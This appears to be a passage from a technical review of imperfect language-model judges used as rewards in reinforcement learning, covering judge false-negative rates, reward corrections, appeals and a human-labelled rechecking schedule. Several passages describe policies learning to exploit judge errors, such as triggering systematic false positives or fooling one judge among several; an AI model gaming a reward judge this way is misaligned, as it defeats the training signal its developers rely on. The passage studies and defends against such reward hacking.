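Liu and colleagues validated GPT-4o as a judge, but the training reward came from Qwen2.5-VL-72B with a simpler prompt. No comparison with human raters covers that setup, so its false-negative rate could be higher or lower than GPT-4o's.

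Their test with a third judge shows how much the choice of judge can matter. On V* Bench questions about several objects, people rated the trained model's crops sufficient in 38 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for GPT-4o and 37 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's overall percentages were also closer than GPT-4o's to the human ones for all three models. Similar percentages don't prove that Gemini agreed with people case by case, but the results make it hard to assume that one judge's error rates apply to another.

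*HiPRAG* does better here because it audited the same two judges that scored the training runs. However, its sample came from test questions, as did Liu and colleagues' sample. The passages in the other two studies came from the web and Wikipedia, so no policy had adapted them to a judge.

Samples taken after training can also miss false rejections that mattered earlier, because the policy may have learned to avoid the forms that the judge rejects. The measured false-negative rate would then be too low.

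Liu and colleagues also generated only one response per question from each model, with randomness turned off, so their data can't show whether a reader tends to reject all the sufficient crops in a GRPO group or only some. The published breakdowns are by dataset, model and question type, and none compares false-negative rates by length or format, which the policy can change.

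## Repairing the reward and rechecking it during training

Once human labels show that a proxy judge rejects many sufficient outputs, the team can change the judge's verdicts, change how training uses them, or stop using them on some questions. Researchers have tested the more elaborate repairs only on final answers, nearly all in mathematics, so applying them to descriptions, crops or retrieved passages assumes they will also work there.

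### Re-examining rejected answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two larger language models re-examined these, and both judged 87,000 of them correct, which gives the false omission rate of 38.5 percent mentioned earlier. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and agreed with the models on 199.

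In their abstract, Xu and colleagues give this figure as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote about a million responses, so the false negatives were actually about 9 percent of them. If nearly all the other responses were in the right format and correctly accepted, the false-negative rate was about 10 percent.

The false-negative rate was higher during training, which used questions chosen for their difficulty. About 20 percent of rollouts were false negatives. Early on, the checker rejected every attempt on 50 percent of questions, but the two models found no right answer among the attempts on only 35 percent. The policy had solved the other 15 percent of questions at least once but got no training signal from them.

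The repair, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 159,000 examples to judge whether an answer is right, given the problem and the stored answer. The training code calls TinyV only after the rule-based checker rejects an answer, so it can overturn a rejection but not an acceptance. Using TinyV adds 6 percent to the training time. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two policies after training with the checker alone and with TinyV added.

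| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: checker | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: checker | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| **Average** | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

The reported gain of "up to 10%" is the 10-point difference on HardVerify-Math, a benchmark Xu and colleagues built from 250 questions whose answers are hard to check by rule. They also trained on questions known to produce false negatives. On the other benchmarks, the change ranged from −1.2 to +4.8 points. They graded those benchmarks with the rule-based checker, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

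More accurate checkers often help training less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that classified answers far better than a standard rule-based library but added only 0.8 points when used as a reward. They also note that nobody has reported TinyV's false-positive rate.

In a sufficiency reward, a model like TinyV would compare the reader's answer with the stored one. It could recover correct answers that the matcher rejected, but it couldn't help when the reader's answer was wrong. In the earlier example, the reader failed 15 percent of the time, the matcher 10 percent and the stored answers 3 percent. Recovering 70 percent of the matcher's failures would lower the false-negative rate only from 26 to 20 percent.

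### Correcting for measured error rates

A different repair leaves the verdicts alone and adjusts the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* describes a judge by its false-negative rate f and false-positive rate g, and derives two adjustments from them. The backward correction replaces the judge's reward r, which is 0 or 1, with:

corrected reward = (r − g) / (1 − f − g)

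For the invented judge with f at 15 percent and g at 10 percent, an accepted output earns 1.20 and a rejected one earns −0.13. Sufficient outputs then earn 1 on average and insufficient ones earn 0, just as with a perfect judge. But the correction doesn't show which rejections are wrong, so a falsely rejected output still earns −0.13.

The forward correction requires only f. It replaces the advantage with f for an accepted output and f − 1 for a rejected one, here +0.15 and −0.85. These values average to zero for sufficient outputs and to −0.75 for insufficient ones. Training therefore makes sufficient outputs more likely only indirectly, by making insufficient ones less likely.

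Cai and colleagues estimate f during training by sending each rejected answer to TinyV with a probability of 10 percent and scaling up the number of rejections it overturns. Suppose the checker accepts 510 of 1,000 answers and rejects 490. If TinyV re-examines 49 of the rejected answers and overturns 9 rejections, the estimated number of false negatives is 90, and the estimate of f is 90 / (90 + 510), or 15 percent. Each new estimate gets a weight of 0.1 in a running average.

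This assumes that TinyV never overturns a correct rejection. If it does, the estimate can be badly wrong while the policy is weak. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 answers are right and f is truly 15 percent. The checker accepts 85 right answers and rejects the other 15, along with all 900 wrong ones. If an appeal model reviewed every rejection, recovering 70 percent of the false negatives but also accepting 10 percent of the wrong answers, it would overturn about 100 rejections. The estimate of f would then be 54 percent.

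Something similar may have happened in the experiments. In two logged runs, TinyV re-examined 8.1 and 9.3 percent of all rollouts and overturned 23 and 27 percent of those rejections. With the default appeal probability, these figures imply average false-negative rates of about 49 and 78 percent. Rates this high are hard to believe, because the training questions came from a collection that Xu and colleagues describe as having easily checked answers.

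The forward correction still gave the best average accuracy over six benchmarks for all four models.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Checker with appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

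Appeals alone did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models, even though the appeal model was the same TinyV. When answers are easy to check, there are few false negatives to recover. Only a tenth of rejections went to appeal, so two equally good rejected answers in a group could also get different rewards.

El Mansouri and colleagues also use the backward correction, but they measure both error rates before training. They set aside about 1,500 grade-school problems, a fifth of the collection, and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing their numbers. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2 percent of the correct answers and accepted 2.0 percent of the altered ones. Correcting for these rates raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5 to 59.2 percent. Three other pairs of policy and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points on the same problems, and two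 pairs gained 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming tasks.

Reference answers and altered copies of them may not resemble what a policy writes, so measuring a sufficiency reward's error rates requires human labels on the policy's own outputs.

### Corrections and the learning rate

These corrections might do no more than change the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the policy. The algebra largely supports this objection. After subtracting the group mean m, the backward correction gives:

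corrected advantage = (r − m) / J

When J is 0.75, every advantage grows by a third, including the negative advantage of a falsely rejected output. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this increase. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the division by the current group's standard deviation, and El Mansouri and colleagues either skip it or use a different divisor.

The factor 1/J changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. A team could lower the penalty's weight instead and get the same benefit without knowing the error rates.

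El Mansouri and colleagues also tested the version in which the correction cancels, leaving the advantages the same as without correction. Accuracy should therefore differ only by chance. It was 75.4 percent with this version and 75.7 without correction in one comparison, 73.1 against 72.4 in another, and 72.8 against 76.5 in a third. They interpret the 3.7-point gap in the third as harm from an incomplete correction, but it more likely reflects variation between runs or a difference in the code. Their full correction for GRPO gained 2.2 to 2.8 points, less than that gap.

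With artificial errors at a J of 0.7, the correction without division raised the small Llama model from 59.8 to 71.0 percent. This is hard to explain as noise removal, because the model reached only 65.7 percent with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regulariser. A larger reward relative to the KL penalty could also explain the result, in which case increasing the reward might have improved the run with perfect rewards too.

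The forward correction also replaces GRPO's group mean with a fixed baseline, a change that has little to do with judge error. Its weights equal the ordinary reward minus a constant, 1 − f. When f is 50 percent, the weights are +0.5 and −0.5, half of the +1 and −1 that Nie and colleagues found to beat GRPO on correctly graded answers. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when they set f to values between 10 and 30 percent, although the true value was 20 percent. The fixed baseline may therefore account for much of the gain.

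They also tested errors that depended on the answer's format. The checker rejected 45 percent of right answers in some formats and 5 percent in others, and it accepted 20 percent of wrong answers. The model trained without correction averaged 17.6 percent, below the untrained model's 20.3, while models trained with the two corrections reached 31.2 and 31.9. But both corrections treat every format alike, so they can't have removed the bias between formats.

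A direct test would be to train on the uncorrected rewards with the same baseline and scale as the corrected run, but without using the measured error rates. If the results match, the correction adds nothing.

The objection fails when a correction treats some questions or outputs differently from others. El Mansouri and colleagues' version for GRPO does so by dividing by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. If the judge rejected 15 percent of sufficient outputs and accepted no insufficient ones, this correction with perfect estimates would strengthen the update by about 9 percent on questions where a tenth of outputs are sufficient, and by about 66 percent where nine-tenths are.

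Estimates from small groups can be badly wrong, though. If the invented judge accepts seven outputs out of eight, the estimated variance is slightly negative, and the code replaces it with a small positive number. If that number were 0.01, the rejected output would get an advantage of −11.7, compared with −2.65 under ordinary GRPO.

Using a separate error rate for each type of output changes more than the step size. In the earlier example, the judge rejected 40 percent of sufficient terse descriptions and 10 percent of sufficient verbose ones, and the reward subtracted 0.2 for verbosity.

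| | True reward | Uncorrected | One correction for both types | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Terse** | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **Verbose** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Correcting both types with the average rate of 25 percent doubles the advantage of the wrong type, while correcting each type with its own rate restores the true ranking. Separate rates require reliable labels for each type, because overestimating a type's false-negative rate rewards the policy for producing more of that type. They also don't help with questions on which the judge rejects every answer. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when the stored answers were the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rate.

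### Repeated judging and appeals

Running the judge several times can improve its verdicts. The team can accept an output if any verdict is favourable, or if most are. The table gives J for one verdict and for three independent verdicts.

| False-negative rate | False-positive rate | One judgement | Any of three | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

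Accepting on any favourable verdict out of three reduces a false-negative rate of 20 percent to 0.8 percent, because a false rejection then requires all three judgements to be wrong. It also raises the false-positive rate from 5 to 14 percent. A majority vote reduces the false-negative rate only to 10 percent, but it lowers the false-positive rate to 0.7 percent, so it gives the higher J. When the false-negative rate is 50 percent, a majority vote doesn't reduce it, and accepting on any favourable verdict is much better.

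Shared errors undo most of the gain from repeating the judgement. Suppose three-quarters of the false negatives, and three-quarters of the false positives, come from outputs that the judge gets wrong every time. A single judgement still has a false-negative rate of 20 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. With three judgements, J is only 0.78 if one favourable verdict is enough and 0.80 with a majority vote. If every error is shared, J stays at 0.75 despite three times the computation.

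Running the same judge several times helps with unlucky samples, but not with reasoning the judge can't do or with a wrong reference answer. Judges built on different models may share fewer mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which methods for combining correlated judges closed at most 11 percent of the gap to voting by independent judges. They found no tests of such methods in reinforcement learning.

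An appeal is cheaper, because a second judge sees only the rejections. Suppose the first judge again has error rates of 20 and 5 percent, and the appeal recovers 70 percent of false negatives but also accepts 10 percent of rejected insufficient outputs:

false-negative rate = 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

false-positive rate = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%

J rises from 0.75 to about 0.80, but false positives nearly triple. The appeal would lower J if the first judge's false-negative rate were 10 percent, from 0.85 to 0.825. In general, it raises J only if:

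f × share recovered > (1 − g) × share wrongly accepted

A higher J is not enough if the new false positives are systematic, because a policy can learn to trigger them. If rejections can be appealed, or if any one favourable verdict is enough for acceptance, the policy has to fool only one judge. The team should therefore have people label a sample of overturned rejections before using an appeal in training.

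### Simpler choices

Dropping questions that the reader fails even with the full source removes many wrong stored answers and many questions the reader can't answer. This check requires only a few reader calls per question, made once, whereas repeated judging adds calls for every rollout. A question shouldn't be dropped after a single failure, because a reader that succeeds 70 percent of the time would then lose 30 percent of its questions by chance.

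The questions removed will often be the hard ones, and switching off only the sufficiency term keeps the final-answer reward for them. For crops, where failure on the full image is weaker evidence, the team should also try the reader on a few good human-chosen crops.

If the reader fails this check on many questions, the obvious remedy is a stronger one, which needs new human labels and a new run without the source.

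A graded reward, such as the reader's success rate over four attempts, gives partial credit, but GRPO can exaggerate small chance differences in it. Suppose all eight outputs in a group are sufficient and the reader succeeds on each attempt 97 percent of the time. With one attempt per output, the group contains at least one failure 22 percent of the time. With four, this rises to 62 percent. If one of the 32 attempts fails, one output scores 0.75 and the rest score 1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that output an advantage of −2.65, the same as if all four of its attempts had failed. Without the division, its advantage is −0.22, compared with −0.88 for a complete rejection. A graded reward therefore works better with a fixed scale than with division by the group's standard deviation.

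Lowering the weight of the sufficiency term protects the policy only when final answers in the group differ. Suppose all eight outputs are sufficient, four answers are right, and the judge falsely rejects an output that led to a right answer. The table shows the advantage of the rollout with the rejected output.

| Weight of the sufficiency term | Four answers right | All eight answers right |
|---|---|---|
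| 0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +0.84 | −2.65 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | −2.65 |

At a weight of 0.1, the rollout keeps most of its credit when half the answers are right. One way to avoid the penalty in the last column is to skip the sufficiency term whenever every answer in the group is right. But this removes the incentive to improve outputs on questions the policy can already answer, which matters if people will rely on those outputs as evidence.

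### A schedule for rechecking

A repaired judge needs testing on fresh human labels, because it will score too well on the labels that guided the repair. It also needs rechecking as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that works without reference answers, whose false-positive rate rose from 32 to 83 percent as the model writing the answers got stronger. They recommend measuring both the false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a sufficiency reward, it makes sense to measure them partway through as well, while the reward can still be changed.

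| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Run the full-source control and have people label outputs from the starting policy |
| After about a tenth of the planned steps | Label a new sample, since the form of outputs may change quickly at first |
| At each quarter of the run | Label a new sample and compare error rates by output type |
| After changing the judge, its prompt, the matcher or the appeal | Rerun the new version on all earlier labelled outputs and label a fresh sample |
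| At the end | Label a new sample and compare the final policy with the starting one |

Sample size limits what these checks can detect. With 120 sufficient outputs at each of two checkpoints, a rise in the false-negative rate from 20 to 30 percent has a margin of error of 11 points. With 300 at each, the margin is 7 points. If 60 percent of outputs are sufficient, finding 300 requires labelling about 500 at each checkpoint.

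The team should report error rates by type of output, including length, format and question difficulty, and reweight later results to the original mix. In the earlier example, the judge rejected 10 percent of sufficient prose descriptions and 30 percent of sufficient tables. If the policy moves from equal numbers of each to 90 percent prose, the overall false-negative rate falls from 20 to 12 percent, but the reweighted rate is still 20 percent. Measuring the error rate on tables at the later checkpoint requires oversampling them, since few remain.

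If the policy judges its own outputs, as in Li and colleagues' method, its verdicts may change during training. Rerunning the current policy as judge on the labelled outputs from the first checkpoint shows whether they have, and requires no new human labelling.

Several measurements can show between checkpoints that the policy is adapting to the judge:

- The judge's acceptance rate rises, but a second judge that plays no part in training doesn't accept more outputs.
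- The policy abandons a format that people find sufficient, or its outputs grow longer without containing more information.
- More outputs state the answer without the evidence for it.
- The policy takes fewer optional crops or searches, and its final answers get worse.
- Acceptance falls when another model rephrases the outputs without changing their content.

Gupta and Joshi report a case of the last sign, in which a policy trained against a judge of reasoning steps lost 43 percent of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its responses. For a sufficiency reward, people should check a sample of the rephrased outputs, since rephrasing may drop a needed detail.

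Any of these signs is a reason to collect the next round of human labels early, but none proves that the policy is exploiting an error. Outputs may grow longer because they include facts that were missing before, and a second judge may make the same mistakes as the first.

Human labels at checkpoints can reveal a problem but are too infrequent to correct it during training. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker had exploitable false positives, and a trusted checker had to replace it on every second step to prevent collapse. Even then, the policy kept producing the pattern that triggered the errors. Using human judges as the trusted checker in a run the size of Liu and colleagues', with 80 steps of 1,024 rollouts, would take about 41,000 verdicts.

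If the judge's error rates have changed when they are rechecked, the team should switch off the sufficiency term, repair the judge and test it on new labels. If the policy has already learned behavior that scores well with the old judge, restarting from a checkpoint saved before that behavior appeared is safer than relying on the repaired reward to remove it.
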